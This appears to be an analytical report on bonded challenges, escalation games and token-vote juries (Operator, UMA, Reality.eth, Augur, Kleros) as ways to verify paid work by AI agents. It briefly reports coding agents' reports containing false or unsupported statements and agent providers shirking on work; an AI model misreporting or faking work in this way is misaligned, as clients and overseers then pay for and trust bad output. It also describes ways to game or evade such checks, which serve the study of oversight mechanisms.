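Subcontracting adds a timing problem. Tomašev and colleagues make each party answerable to whoever hired it, so the provider is liable to the client for a subcontractor's mistakes and has to recover the loss from the subcontractor. Suppose the provider hires a second agent to look up the addresses and has two days to challenge its work. The provider then delivers the file, and the client finds wrong addresses on the third day. The provider can lose its bond after the subcontractor has been paid and taken its bond back. The provider's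 window to challenge the subcontractor therefore has to stay open at least until the client's window closes.

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes letting anyone challenge a result. A provider posts a bond, does the task and publishes the result with supporting evidence. A challenger posts a bond and presents the error, and the network selects one or more adjudicators. Their ruling is also a bonded claim open to challenge, and the process ends when nobody challenges a result or ruling within its window. Open challenges would help a client that never checks its deliveries, but they would also expose the supplier file to strangers.

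Shi and Joo limit the protocol to tasks where someone can find and demonstrate an error at a reasonable cost. This covers whether the script runs and probably the addresses, but not whether the summary is usable. Their list of applications goes beyond that limit. It includes choosing a set of software libraries for an agent, where a challenger could argue that a library is missing or unsuitable for the task, and two competent programmers could disagree about that.

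### Testing Operator's condition

Shi and Joo base the protocol on one inequality, B > F/P, where B is the bond, F is the cost of challenging, and P is the estimated probability that the claim contains an error. If a check costs $20 and one claim in ten is false, the bond must exceed $200. With a $250 bond, someone who checks a random claim wins $25 on average and spends $20, for an average profit of $5.

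The inequality leaves out what the provider gains by cheating, so it doesn't support Shi and Joo's conclusion that a provider then has no rational reason to cheat. Suppose skipping the work saves the provider $200. Shi and Joo calculate the provider's expected loss as P times the bond, which is $25 here. If the provider also forfeits a $500 fee when caught, the expected loss is $75. Cheating still leaves it $125 better off, even though the condition holds.

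It also gives P two meanings. In the challenger's calculation, P is the chance that a claim is false, while in the provider's it is the chance that a false claim draws a challenge. If challenging is profitable, challengers may well check every claim, and would then catch a cheat far more often than one time in ten.

That would deter cheating, but then false claims would become rare and P would fall. At one false claim in a hundred, a $20 check requires a bond above $2,000, and at one in a thousand, a bond above $20,000. If cheating disappeared completely, no bond would satisfy the condition. P therefore can't be a fixed input, because it depends on how often people check, which itself depends on P.

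### How much cheating and checking to expect

To find the equilibrium, let w be the provider's pay, e the cost it saves by shirking, and B its bond. A challenger spends c to check a claim and receives a share r of the bond if the claim is false. Assume for now that a check always finds shirking and that every ruling is correct. Assume also that each claim has one potential challenger and that locking up a bond costs nothing.

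If challengers check a share p of claims, the provider compares two payoffs:

- Working earns w − e.
- Shirking earns w when nobody checks and loses B when somebody does, for an average of (1 − p)w − pB.

These are equal when p = e/(w + B). Every provider shirks if challengers check less often than that, and none do if challengers check more often.

If providers shirk on a share q of jobs, a check earns qrB on average and costs c, so checking breaks even when q = c/(rB). Challengers check everything when q is above that rate and nothing when it is below. Only the combination that satisfies both equalities is stable.

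If w = $500, e = $200, B = $500, r = 0.5 and c = $20, challengers check 20% of claims and providers shirk on 8% of jobs. Four out of five false claims go unchallenged, so the client pays for bad work on 6.4% of jobs, at a cost of $32 per job averaged over all jobs. The second equation is Operator's inequality with an equals sign and a challenger's share added. It gives the rate of cheating at which challengers no longer profit from checking, and that rate is above zero, so some cheating remains.

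The shirking rate does not depend on how much a provider saves by shirking. If skipping the work saved $400 instead of $200, challengers would check 40% of claims, and providers would still shirk on 8% of jobs. To reduce shirking, the designer has to make checking more profitable. Doubling the bond to $1,000 halves the rate to 4%, while keeping the original bond and cutting the cost of a check to $5 lowers it to 2%. A client that does the checking also gets its $500 payment back when it catches shirking, so at the original bond and checking cost it would keep checking until shirking fell to 2.7%.

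Checking the supplier job would likely cost more than $20. The $67 sample of 100 records catches a 94% accurate file only about 73% of the time, so an outside challenger will check only if at least 37% of the files are bad. Lowering that threshold back to 8% would take a bond of about $2,300, more than four times the provider's pay. The larger sample of 400 records costs $267, which is more than the $250 the challenger could win, so no outsider would pay for it.

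### What wrong rulings change

Suppose the adjudicator gets a certain share of rulings wrong, equally often in either direction. The challenger also posts a $500 bond, and the winner takes half of the loser's bond. A false claim can then survive a challenge, and a challenger who is right can lose $500. A check costs $20, and the other figures are the same as before.

| Wrong rulings | Claims that challengers check | Jobs on which providers shirk | Jobs where the client pays for bad work |
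|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| 20% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| 30% | 32% | 80% | 62% |

The damage from wrong rulings grows slowly at first and then very quickly. A challenger gains $250 from a win but loses $500 from a defeat, so a few more wrong rulings can eliminate the profit from checking. Once about 31% of rulings are wrong, a $20 check loses money even if every provider shirks.

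Adjudicator errors can also make it profitable for a client to challenge good work. A client that wins recovers its $500 and takes $250 of the provider's bond, while one that loses forfeits its own bond. With a matching $500 bond, a false challenge is profitable only if the adjudicator is wrong more than 40% of the time, but with a $50 bond that threshold falls to about 6%. A matching bond therefore gives honest providers considerable protection on factual questions, but much less on questions such as whether a summary is usable, where a panel's ruling may be hard to predict.

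### Who checks when nobody cheats

The same arithmetic produces what designers of these systems call the verifier's dilemma. If nobody cheats, challengers earn nothing by checking, so they stop, and cheating becomes safe again. The formulas describe a balance between cheating and checking, but a real market could swing back and forth, with challengers leaving when cheating is rare and returning only after clients have lost money.

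Routine checking can earn very little, as Polymarket's figures show. Nechepurenko found that in November 2025, the first proposal matched the final settlement in 99.90% of cases settled under the newest contract version in the data. If the remaining 0.10% were wrong answers worth $250 each to a challenger, checking a random proposal would earn about 26 cents on average, too little to pay a person to read the rules and look up the result.

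A program might do the checking. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites a UMA bot that answers questions for about half a cent each with roughly 90% accuracy. But if one proposal in a thousand is wrong, a bot with that accuracy would flag more than a hundred correct answers for every wrong one it caught. Someone would still have to review the flagged answers before risking $750 to challenge any of them.

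One remedy is to plant errors. Truebit, a protocol for buying computation from strangers, sometimes directs a worker to submit a wrong answer, without penalty, and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. Checkers cannot tell in advance which answers are planted, so they have a reason to check even when every worker is honest. If the system planted an error in 5% of jobs and paid $400 for each one found, a check would earn $20 on average, enough to cover its cost in the example.

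Planting errors works well for a computation, because the system can produce a result that is definitely wrong and replace it with the right one afterwards. It could also work for supplier addresses if the platform kept the correct file and then gave it to the client. Planting a bad summary is much harder, because every honest reader would have to find it unusable, yet it couldn't be so bad that checkers realized it was planted.

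Another remedy is to pay for checks directly. Shi and Joo suggest subsidizing challengers to investigate results regardless of the expected profit, because they may otherwise ignore obscure tasks where errors seem unlikely. In the example, a provider stops shirking if it expects more than 20% of jobs to be checked. A platform could pay $20 per check to have a random 21% of jobs checked. This would average $4.20 per job, far less than the $32 that clients lose when checking depends on rewards alone. But the platform must commit to the random checks and keep paying for them even when they find nothing.

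A paid checker can also shirk, by approving every file without reading it. Planted errors can help deter this too. If 5% of the files sent to a checker contained planted errors, and the checker lost more than $400 for each one it missed, skipping a $20 check would be unprofitable.

AI agents' mistakes may ease the dilemma for a while. Once more than 8% of claims are false for any reason, checking every claim pays, and a provider that shirks will be caught. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported statement in 37% of coding agents' reports, although many of those were too minor to justify withholding payment. If an honest provider fails on 10% of jobs and challengers catch every failure, it loses its $500 fee and $500 bond one time in ten. That averages $100 per job, out of the $300 it would otherwise earn after its own costs. As agents become more reliable, both this loss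 and the reward for checking them shrink.

### What the published dispute rates count

UMA once reported a dispute rate of 1.67% over its first 22,000 or so claims. In a 2025 post, it gave a rate of 2%, and by August of that year it put the rate at about 1.3%. Kota gives about 1.5%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 UMA proposals up to 1 September 2026, or 0.2%. These figures are compatible because they cover different periods and count different events.

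| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UMA, 2025 post | Disputes, all UMA claims | 2% |
| UMA, August 2025 | Disputes, all UMA claims | About 1.3% |
| Nechepurenko | Disputes, Polymarket proposals to November 2025 | 1.0% |
| Nechepurenko | Second disputes only, same proposals | 0.16% |
| Jia and colleagues | Disputes, Polymarket's UMA proposals to September 2026 | 0.2% |

A figure of "0.2%" can therefore mean two things. Up to November 2025, about 0.16% of proposals drew a second dispute, after which UMA's vote decides the market. The 0.2% from Jia and colleagues also includes first disputes that never reached a vote.

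The overall dispute rate in Nechepurenko's data fell from 2.6% of proposals under one early contract version to 0.26% under the newest. If the two datasets cover the same contracts, the rate for the nine months after November 2025 was about 0.14%. The newest version lets Polymarket limit who may propose, which probably explains part of the fall. The number of proposals also grew about thirteenfold in those nine months, and the new markets may have been easier to settle.

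A question that has been reset is much more likely to be disputed than a new one. Users disputed 253 of the 1,477 replacement requests, or about one in six, compared with fewer than one in a hundred first requests. For agent jobs, this suggests that a second attempt resolves most disagreements without another dispute, but that the remaining cases are much harder than average.

A UMA post said that more than 80% of disputes were about timing rather than a wrong answer, leaving about 0.4% of all claims with a substantive challenge. The same post then said that voters agree on 99.6% of the questions that reach a vote. That figure seems to come from subtracting the 0.4% from 100%. If so, it is the share of all claims that face no substantive challenge, and it doesn't show how often voters agree on the claims they vote on.

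### Errors that nobody disputes

A low dispute rate could mean that nearly every claim is true, or that hardly anyone is checking. In the worked example, 8% of claims are false and challengers check 20% of claims, so they dispute 1.6% of all claims, which is within the range that UMA has published. The client pays for the 6.4% of claims that are false but unchecked, four times the share that is disputed.

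On 5 July 2025, the Houston Astros beat the Los Angeles Dodgers 18–1, but Polymarket's market on the game paid out for the Dodgers. The rules were clear and every major sports outlet had the score. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market*, UMA blamed a technical glitch and the absence of a dispute. Polymarket Guide's *Astros vs. Dodgers* puts traders' losses at more than $217,000, while the CryptoSlate article gives $217,000 as the size of the market. Polymarket refunded the affected users.

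A $750 bond would have stopped the payout, and holders of Astros shares had good reason to post one. Probably nobody with a stake was watching during those two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* lists four places where a new proposal appears. Two are chat channels and one is UMA's own site, which mainly experienced users follow. The fourth is the rules section of the market's page, where most traders overlook it.

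A month after the baseball game, UMA wrote that "incorrect proposals don't cause resolution errors", which is true only when someone disputes them. An undisputed wrong answer becomes the final settlement, so it counts as a match in the agreement rate. Nechepurenko therefore warns against reading the 99.90% as an accuracy rate. UMA's figures for its proposers would have the same problem if UMA scored them against final settlements.

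None of these counts measures the error rate, which would require checking a random sample of undisputed claims against their original sources. If a sample of 600 contained no errors, the error rate would be below 0.5% with 95% confidence. One person could check 600 baseball scores in a few days, but checking 600 supplier files would cost about $40,000 even with the small $67 check, which would still miss many of the bad files.

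## Disputes settled by raising the bond

An escalation game postpones a vote like UMA's by letting the two sides keep raising the bond. Most disputes should end when one side gives up, so a slow or expensive adjudicator has to rule only when neither does. The two main designs are Reality.eth, a set of Ethereum contracts that collect bonded answers to questions, and Augur, a prediction market that opened in 2018.

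### Doubling the bond in Reality.eth

Under the rules in Reality.eth's *White paper*, whoever asks a question sets a time limit and names an arbitrator. Anyone can answer by posting a bond. Each later answer must come with at least double the previous bond, and it restarts the time limit. If the time limit passes without a new answer, the last answer becomes final. Before then, anyone can pay the arbitrator to rule, which freezes the question until the ruling arrives.

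Suppose the escrow for the $500 supplier job pays according to the answer to a Reality.eth question: "Did the provider complete the job?" The question has a one-day limit. The file is good, but the client wants its money back. An outsider checks the file and takes over the provider's side at the fifth answer.

| Answer | Who posts | Bond | Total locked | Who gets the $500 if nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
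| Done | Provider | $10 | $10 | Provider |
| Not done | Client | $20 | $30 | Client |
| Done | Provider | $40 | $70 | Provider |
| Not done | Client | $80 | $150 | Client |
| Done | Outsider | $160 | $310 | Provider |
| Not done | Client | $320 | $630 | Client |
| Done | Outsider | $640 | $1,270 | Provider |

The client gives up, and "done" becomes final a day later. The provider gets back its $50 and takes the client's first bond of $20. It also receives $40 from the outsider, because anyone who takes over another person's answer owes that person an amount equal to their last bond. The outsider gets back its $800 and takes the client's other two bonds, worth $400, but pays the provider the $40 out of that. So the provider gains $60 on top of its pay, the outsider gains $360, and the client loses $420 in bonds as well as the $500.

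If neither side gave up, 17 doublings would raise the bond from $10 to $1,310,720. If each side waited until the end of its one-day window, the doublings would take 17 days, plus one more for the last answer to become final. The provider would have locked up $873,810 and the client $1,747,620.

The arbitrator should end the dispute long before that. According to Reality.eth, people will usually request arbitration only once the bond they stand to gain is larger than the arbitrator's fee. If a ruling costs $200, it makes sense for the provider's side to pay for one when the client posts a $320 bond. The losing side's bond then covers the cost of the ruling.

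### Augur's dispute rounds and fork

Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015), in *Augur*, a white paper they revised in 2018, set each dispute bond with a formula, B = 2A − 3S. A is the total stake on all answers so far, and S is the stake already on the answer the disputer prefers. Users stake Augur's own token, REP, but dollars make the comparison with Reality.eth easier:

| Dispute | Bond | Stake on "done" | Stake on "not done" |
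|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | | $10 | $0 |
| 1 | $20 | $10 | $20 |
| 2 | $30 | $40 | $20 |
| 3 | $60 | $40 | $80 |
| 4 | $120 | $160 | $80 |

After each successful dispute, the leading answer has exactly twice as much money staked on it as all the other answers combined. If it becomes final, its backers share the losing stakes, which gives them a 50% return on their own. Many people can contribute to one bond, and they get their money back if they don't fill it in time.

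Each round lasts a week. If someone fills a bond of at least 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million tokens, Augur forks. It creates a separate version of the token for each possible answer, and holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into the version they think is true. They cannot move them back. Augur accepts the answer whose version receives the most tokens. Two sides starting from the minimum stake of 0.35 REP can exchange at most 20 disputes before a fork, which could take about five months.

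Peterson and colleagues expect nobody to trade in a version of Augur whose token holders lied, so tokens in that version should become worthless. To win a fork with a false answer, an attacker has to move more tokens to the false version than honest holders move to the true one, and then loses the value of the tokens moved. If honest holders move a share S of all tokens, the attack costs about S times the market value of REP, Augur's token. To deter the attack, that cost has to exceed everything the attacker could capture, including winnings from outside bets that copy Augur's results.

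The 2018 version of the white paper assumed that honest holders would move at least 20% of REP tokens and that outside bets would be at most half the size of Augur's own markets. Under those assumptions, REP has to be worth 7.5 times the money in Augur's markets. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019) raised the assumed turnout to 50% in the second edition of *Augur*, because holders who missed the deadline would now lose their tokens. This reduced the required ratio to 3, but they aimed for 5 for safety. They also shortened the first dispute round to a day and cut the disputers' return to 40% by destroying a fifth of the losing stake.

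### Why the truth should win

The argument works backwards from the fork. If a fork would favour the truth, then backing the truth in the round before it earns a guaranteed return of 40% or 50%, so somebody will put up the money. The same applies to every earlier round. Peterson and colleagues conclude that "all false tentative outcomes will be successfully disputed". Since false answers lose money, people who understand this won't submit them, so there should be few.

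For this to work, outsiders must be able to tell which answer is true, have enough money to back it, and trust that the last resort will agree with them. They must also be fairly sure of winning, because they stand to lose more than they can gain. In Reality.eth, an outsider who posts $20 against a false $10 answer gains $10 if right and loses $20 if wrong, so the bet pays only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. Augur's 50% return requires the same confidence, and its 40% return requires 71%. Backing somebody else's answer in Reality.eth requires even more. The outsider in the example posted $160 to win $80 and owed the provider $40 of that, so they had to be 80% sure.

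These figures leave out the cost of checking. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system that compensates people for damage done by agents, and derives a general threshold for challengers that includes this cost. A challenger can expect a profit only if their chance of winning exceeds (γ + c/b)/(1 + γ), where b is the bond to be won, γ is the size of the challenger's bond relative to b, and c is the cost of checking. If bonds double and checking the sample of supplier records costs $67, a challenger would have to be certain of winning just to break even against a false bond of $67, and would lose money against a smaller one even if certain.

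### What outsiders can see

The small sample may not give an outsider enough confidence to bet, even when the client lets them see the file. Suppose the file is equally likely to be good (98% accurate) or bad (94% accurate). If the sample passes, the chance that the file is good rises only to about 77%, which is too low to justify taking over the provider's side. If the sample fails, the file is about 93% likely to be bad, which is enough to justify backing the client. But more than half of the samples will pass, and the outsider will then not bet. The provider's standing bond would have to exceed about $500 before checking paid for itself, even if every ruling were correct and nobody raised the bond again.

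If the file is private, outsiders can't take part in the dispute, so the client and provider can only outbid each other or pay the arbitrator. Publishing only part of the evidence can also be risky. Peterson and colleagues describe a market creator who controls the website named as the source for the result and changes it after each round of disputes, so honest people lose money whichever answer wins. A provider who hosted its own run log could do the same. Posting a cryptographic hash of the log at delivery would prevent this by making later changes detectable.

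Whether the summary is "usable" is a worse question for an escalation game. If an arbitrator is about equally likely to rule either way, no outsider has the two-thirds confidence needed to join. Prediction markets have had similar trouble with questions that seemed factual. In 2006, North Korea fired a missile that landed outside its airspace, and the world's press reported it, but the betting site TradeSports ruled that it didn't count because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The forum discussion *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* describes a market on Augur itself about which party would control the US House after the midterm elections. The literal wording and the apparent intention supported different answers, and a longer dispute could have split the token, with honest people on both sides.

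Augur's reporters are supposed to mark ambiguous or subjective questions "invalid", which divides the money equally among the possible answers. In the supplier job, each side would get $250. A client could then recover half its money by writing a vague order, although it would lose a separate bond for creating an invalid question.

### When one side has more money

Suppose instead that the file is bad, no outsider joins, and the client has $500 to spend on bonds. It can post $20, $80 and $320, but its next bond would be $1,280. A provider with $850 can therefore outlast it and collect the client's $420 as well as the payment. The client would have $80 left and could still win if the arbitrator charged less than that. A client with a limited budget should set aside the arbitrator's fee before posting any bonds.

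Bonds also give the parties a reason to continue with a weak case. Suppose the client has posted $100 and the provider's answer, backed by $160, currently stands. If the client posts another $320 and wins, it recovers its $100, takes $210 from the provider and keeps the $500. Ignoring further raises, this is worth trying if the client has a 28% chance of winning. An outsider with nothing at stake would need a much higher chance.

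Reality.eth sets no upper limit on a bond, so a rich party can skip the smaller early bonds. Opening with $10,000 would force an opponent to post $20,000 to outbid it. But anyone who paid the arbitrator and was right would win the $10,000, so the tactic is dangerous for a liar if the arbitrator is affordable and honest.

Augur's 2019 rules slow down large disputes. If a bond exceeds 0.02% of all REP, or 2,200 tokens, the next round waits for a new weekly window. Peterson and colleagues wanted to give honest users time to raise money, because otherwise a false answer could win before they were able to dispute it. A bug report copied in Vulners' *Augur* described a more direct attack, in which the attacker could make the initial stake as large as they liked by sending tokens to the right contract. The first dispute requires twice the initial stake, so anyone who staked more than a third of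 all REP could give an answer that nobody had enough tokens to dispute.

### Delay by agreeing

A party that expects to lose may want to delay the result. Opposing the right answer gets expensive quickly, but Reality.eth also lets anyone repeat the current answer, and each repetition restarts the waiting period. Just before the provider's $10 answer of "done" becomes final, the client can post "done" again for $20, then for $40 a day later and $80 the day after that.

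The client has now delayed the result by three days. All its answers were right, so it gets its $140 back, less the $10 it owes the provider for taking over the provider's answer. If an ERC-8183 escrow expires during those three days, the client can also collect the $500 refund. The provider could ask for arbitration, but the escrow might expire before the ruling. The published rules make this tactic possible, but it is not a recorded attack. The escrow contract could prevent it by suspending expiry while the question is open.

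Augur doesn't allow users to dispute in favour of the answer that already stands. A person with two wallets could still dispute the answer from one and restore it from the other, recovering most of the losing wallet's stake through the winning one. The 2019 rules make this more expensive by destroying a fifth of that stake.

No other open question can become final while a fork lasts. If Augur settled agent jobs, a dispute over one supplier file could therefore delay payment on thousands of unrelated jobs for up to 60 days.

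### Answers that nobody watches

An escalation game starts only when someone posts a second answer. It would not have prevented Polymarket's payout on the wrong baseball team, because nobody objected in time. Reality.eth's designers worried that an attacker could deliberately get a false answer past everyone by flooding the system with correctly answered questions. The attacker can answer their own questions and recover their money, so flooding costs little more than transaction fees. The arbitrator can make it more expensive by charging a fee for each question. But in a busy marketplace for agents, thousands of honestly reported jobs would hide a false claim just as well, and the fee would apply to all of them.

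Copying can also discourage people from checking. Someone may spend $67 on a sample, only for a program to see their pending answer and post it first. Reality.eth lets them post the bond with a scrambled answer and reveal it within an eighth of the time limit, which is three hours if the limit is one day. If they miss that deadline, they lose the bond.

### Who gives the last ruling

Reality.eth accepts any contract as an arbitrator, and its designers acknowledge that an unreliable arbitrator makes the answers unreliable. In an agent job, the client would probably write the question and so choose the arbitrator. A client that secretly controlled the arbitrator could let the provider post larger and larger bonds, then rule for itself and collect them. This is worse for the provider than a client acting as its own ERC-8183 evaluator, because the provider loses its bonds as well as its pay.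 The provider therefore has to check the arbitrator before accepting the job. One possible arbitrator is Kleros, which draws juries from people who have staked its token. *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer*, which uses Reality.eth's former name, describes the connection between the two systems.

Augur relies on its token holders instead of a named arbitrator, but they might not be trustworthy. In *Cryptoeconomic oracles*, another forum discussion, a participant points out that someone with a majority of the tokens could also win the fork. The money in Augur's markets goes to the version with the most tokens, even if its answer is false. The attacker's tokens might become worthless afterwards, but that would not return the $500 to the client.

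### How often disputes escalated, and Augur's first fork

There appears to be no public count of how many Reality.eth questions received a second answer or went to an arbitrator, so it is unclear how well the doubling rule settles disputes in practice. Augur's record is clearer for forks, the last stage of its dispute process. No dispute caused a fork between Augur's opening in 2018 and 2026, when one of its own contributors organised one.

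In October 2025, Omelchenko reported in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* that the contributor, Micah Zoltu, had collected 200,000 REP to imitate an attack. The donors knew they would lose their tokens. Zoltu wanted to see the mechanism work and to remove holders who were no longer paying attention. Augur had no active markets by then, and its old interface no longer loaded properly, so volunteers had to build a basic one for the test.

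The disputed question concerned NASA's Artemis II moon mission, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*. Augur's *Phase 1* described an eight-week escalation game, and Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed* listed the fork for 4 June 2026. The final bond of 275,000 REP was worth about $239,000 at the next day's price of $0.87 (MarketBeat, 2026). At that point the losing side has staked about two-thirds as much on its answer, or 183,000 REP, which is consistent with the amount Zoltu raised.

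CoinGecko's *AUGUR REPV2_YES_1 Price* later listed a new token whose name suggests that "yes" won. Its supply was 6.5 million, compared with 11 million tokens before the fork. If that was the final count, about 40% of the old tokens went to another version or never moved. Holders had months of public warning, and those who did nothing stood to lose everything. The turnout was above the 50% that the 2019 white paper assumed, but a real attacker would not give so much notice. No traders' money was at stake in the test, so nobody could profit by backing the false answer, and it provides little evidence of how holders would behave if such a profit were possible.

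The new token had a total market value of about $5 million. At Augur's target ratio of 5, that would protect about $1 million in escrow, or 2,000 open jobs at $500 each. Raising a bond would be difficult well before that limit. CoinGecko recorded only $242 of trading in a day, so a client who needed $500 of REP to dispute a false "done" could not count on finding that much for sale. The Lituus Foundation, which funds Augur's revival, has proposed a new oracle called Augur Lituus that other platforms could use.

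## Token votes and randomly drawn juries

If neither side of an escalation game gives up, someone else has to decide the dispute. UMA and Kleros both leave the decision to strangers who have staked tokens. UMA lets every staker vote on every dispute and weights each vote by the tokens staked, while Kleros draws a few jurors for each case. Neither system can look up the right answer, so both reward people who vote with the winning side and penalize those who don't.

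### UMA's vote

A voting round lasts 48 hours, according to UMA's *Voting*. During the first 24 hours, voters commit their votes by submitting them in encrypted form. They reveal them during the next 24 hours, and unrevealed votes don't count. Because votes stay hidden until everyone has committed, latecomers can't copy the leading answer. Only one round runs at a time, so a new dispute can wait up to 48 hours for its round to begin, according to Polymarket Guide's *Voting*.

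Under UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer must pass two thresholds. Votes must total at least 5 million tokens, and one answer must receive votes equal to 65% of all staked tokens, including those whose owners don't vote. In practice only the second threshold matters. *UMA Emissions Reduction #3* (Lee, June 2026) reports rewards and a staking return that imply about 20 million tokens were staked, so about 13 million had to back the same answer.

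The 65% figure dates from a 2025 forum proposal, *Increase SPAT to 65%*, which raised it from 50%. Average turnout that year had been 92% of staked tokens, at which the leading answer needs about 71% of the votes cast. At the lowest turnout, 67%, it would need 97%.

When a vote misses a threshold, it moves to the next round, as happened to 14 votes in the year before the proposal. The leading answer averaged 45% of the stake in the first round. Thirteen of the votes passed in the second round with an average of 77%, and the last passed in the third with 59%. The proposal presents this as voters converging on a stronger consensus. The figures are consistent with voters changing their minds after more discussion, but also with voters seeing from the revealed votes which answer was ahead and switching to avoid a penalty.

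UMA deletes a request after four failed rounds according to its documentation, or five according to the proposal. If there is no ruling, an ERC-8183 client could take the refund at expiry.

### What a UMA voter earns by checking

UMA takes 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote and divides the money among those who voted correctly, in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a voter stakes $10,000 and 80% of all stake is on the winning side. The voter gains $2.50 if right and loses $10 if wrong. Reading the evidence is worth about $1.88 to the voter if it raises the chance of being right from 80% to 95%. That pays for less than six minutes of work at $20 an hour. A voter would need a stake of about $360,000 to justify the $67 sample of supplier records.

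Guessing is always better than not voting, because the penalty for a missed vote is the same as for a wrong one. High turnout is therefore weak evidence that voters study the questions. At the 20.7% annual return that Lee reported, 207 missed votes would cancel a year's staking rewards. UMA's voters faced 291 requests in the first months of 2025. One voter complained to Lee that voting had become a costly daily task. Lee answered that the penalty was meant to make not voting expensive, but offered to consider a lower one because the number of votes had grown.

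Many of UMA's questions are easy to check. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 3,323 votes held before June 2026, and 54% ended in a ruling that someone had proposed an answer too early. A voter can often confirm this by comparing the proposal's date with the question's rules.

For harder questions, Liu and colleagues argue that a penalty proportional to stake may not cover the cost of checking. They propose setting a separate reward for each dispute and having a trusted reviewer who can slash voters' stakes for a wrong ruling. In their simulations, a reward of about $120 would attract enough stake in 99% of the markets they could secure if a check cost each voter $1 on average, and the reward would need to be about $480 if a check cost $4.

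Their formula requires $769 of stake to protect a $500 job. One voter could supply all of that, making the vote equivalent to a single evaluator with a deposit. They also assume that every question has a correct answer, but there may not be one for the supplier summary.

### Drawn juries in Kleros and Accord

Kleros has separate courts for different kinds of dispute. People stake its token, PNK, in a court, and someone with 2% of the court's stake has a 2% chance of being drawn for each seat on a jury. The same person can win several seats and cast a vote for each (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023, *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum*). Both parties must pay a fee, and a party that doesn't pay loses by default.

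Jurors who vote for the final ruling share the fees for their round, according to Kleros' *Uncommon answers*. The others lose a fixed percentage, called alpha, of the court's minimum stake. In the test-network settings for version 2 of Kleros, the top court has a minimum stake of 150 PNK and an alpha of 50%, so each losing vote costs 75 PNK. That court hides votes until the reveal, but two courts below it do not, so jurors there can wait to see how others have voted before voting themselves.

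Each appeal creates a panel of twice the previous size plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. Once a panel reaches a set size, the next appeal moves the case to the parent court. A forum post, *Explaination of "Jump" and "Alpha" parameters*, gives the example of a court with a limit of 100 jurors. An appeal from a panel of 80 stays in that court and goes to 161 jurors, and the next appeal goes to the parent court. Parent courts are more general, so appeals could move a dispute about data cleaning from jurors who know the subject to a panel without that knowledge.

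*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) adapts this design for Solana, another blockchain. It also draws jurors in proportion to stake, but no account can hold two seats on the same panel, and every juror has one vote. A large holder can still get around this by dividing the stake among several accounts. Appeals stop at 31 jurors.

| | UMA | Kleros | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Any staker | Jurors drawn by stake | Jurors drawn by stake |
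| Weight of a vote | Tokens staked | One vote per seat; a juror can hold several | One vote per juror |
| Agreement needed | 65% of all staked tokens | More votes than any other option | More votes than any other option, or the median of the jurors' figures |
| Cost of a losing vote | 0.1% of the voter's stake | A share of the court's minimum stake | A share of the court's minimum stake |
| Second look | A new round only if a threshold is missed | Appeal to a larger panel | Appeal to a larger panel, up to 31 |

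The median option would let an Accord jury award part of the $500. But by default, jurors avoid a penalty only if their figure is within 1% of the final figure. If the ruling were $350, a juror who had said $340 would lose money. So jurors would have good reason to pick an obvious figure, such as half the price, whatever they thought of the file.

### One juror's payoff

Schuh works through a dispute over a $2,000 freelance job. Three jurors receive $5 each, the case takes about four days, and a juror who votes against the final ruling loses 200 units of stake. If the stake is in dollars, that penalty is 40 times the juror's fee, well above the two to ten times that Schuh elsewhere gives as a common range.

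Take a $20 penalty instead, and suppose three jurors are ruling on the supplier job. One has read the file and is certain it is bad. Ignoring appeals, that juror's pay depends on how the other two vote:

- If all three agree, each earns $5.
- If the juror is in a two-to-one majority, the two winners split the $15 in fees and the loser's $20, so the juror earns $17.50.
- If the juror is alone, the loss is $20.

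Let h be the chance that each of the other jurors votes to reject the file. Voting to reject then earns 5h² + 35h(1 − h) − 20(1 − h)² on average. The formula for voting to approve is the same with h and 1 − h swapped, so voting to reject earns 25(2h − 1) more on average.

| Chance that each other juror rejects | Average pay for rejecting | Average pay for approving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $7 | −$13 |
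| 70% | $8 | −$2 |
| 50% | $5 | $5 |
| 30% | −$2 | $8 |
| 10% | −$13 | $7 |

The formula does not include the file's quality, so a juror who is certain the file is bad should still approve it if the others will probably approve it. Honest voting pays only when each of the others is more likely than not to vote honestly too. A larger penalty doesn't change this 50% threshold, but it increases the gain from honesty above it and the loss below it.

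Appeals change whose decision a juror has to predict. Kleros and Accord both judge early jurors against the final ruling, so a juror who expects an appeal should vote for whatever the last panel is likely to decide. Kleros argues that this keeps early jurors honest and makes the final decision converge on the truth, but that follows only if jurors expect the last panel to find the truth.

### Ways to agree without reading

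Voters can coordinate on a well-known person's opinion. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, warns that UMA voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large token holders visibly support a wrong answer. Encrypting votes doesn't prevent this, because a large holder can still announce a position in a chat channel. The announcement is believable when a few wallets hold much of the voting power.

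Jurors can also vote for the answer that is usually right without checking the file. Suppose everyone knows that 80% of disputed supplier files are good, and the fee and penalty are still $5 and $20. If the other two jurors always read the file and judge it correctly, a juror who approves every file unread breaks even, so reading is more profitable as long as it costs less than $5. But if the other two also approve everything unread, all three earn $5 for no work, and a juror who reports a bad file loses $20.

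*TRUST* (2025), a proposal for paying strangers to audit AI reasoning, describes the same problem. Between 70% and 85% of the reasoning steps are correct, so an auditor can approve every step and still look fairly accurate. If enough auditors do this, the share of wrong steps that pass the audit can nearly double.

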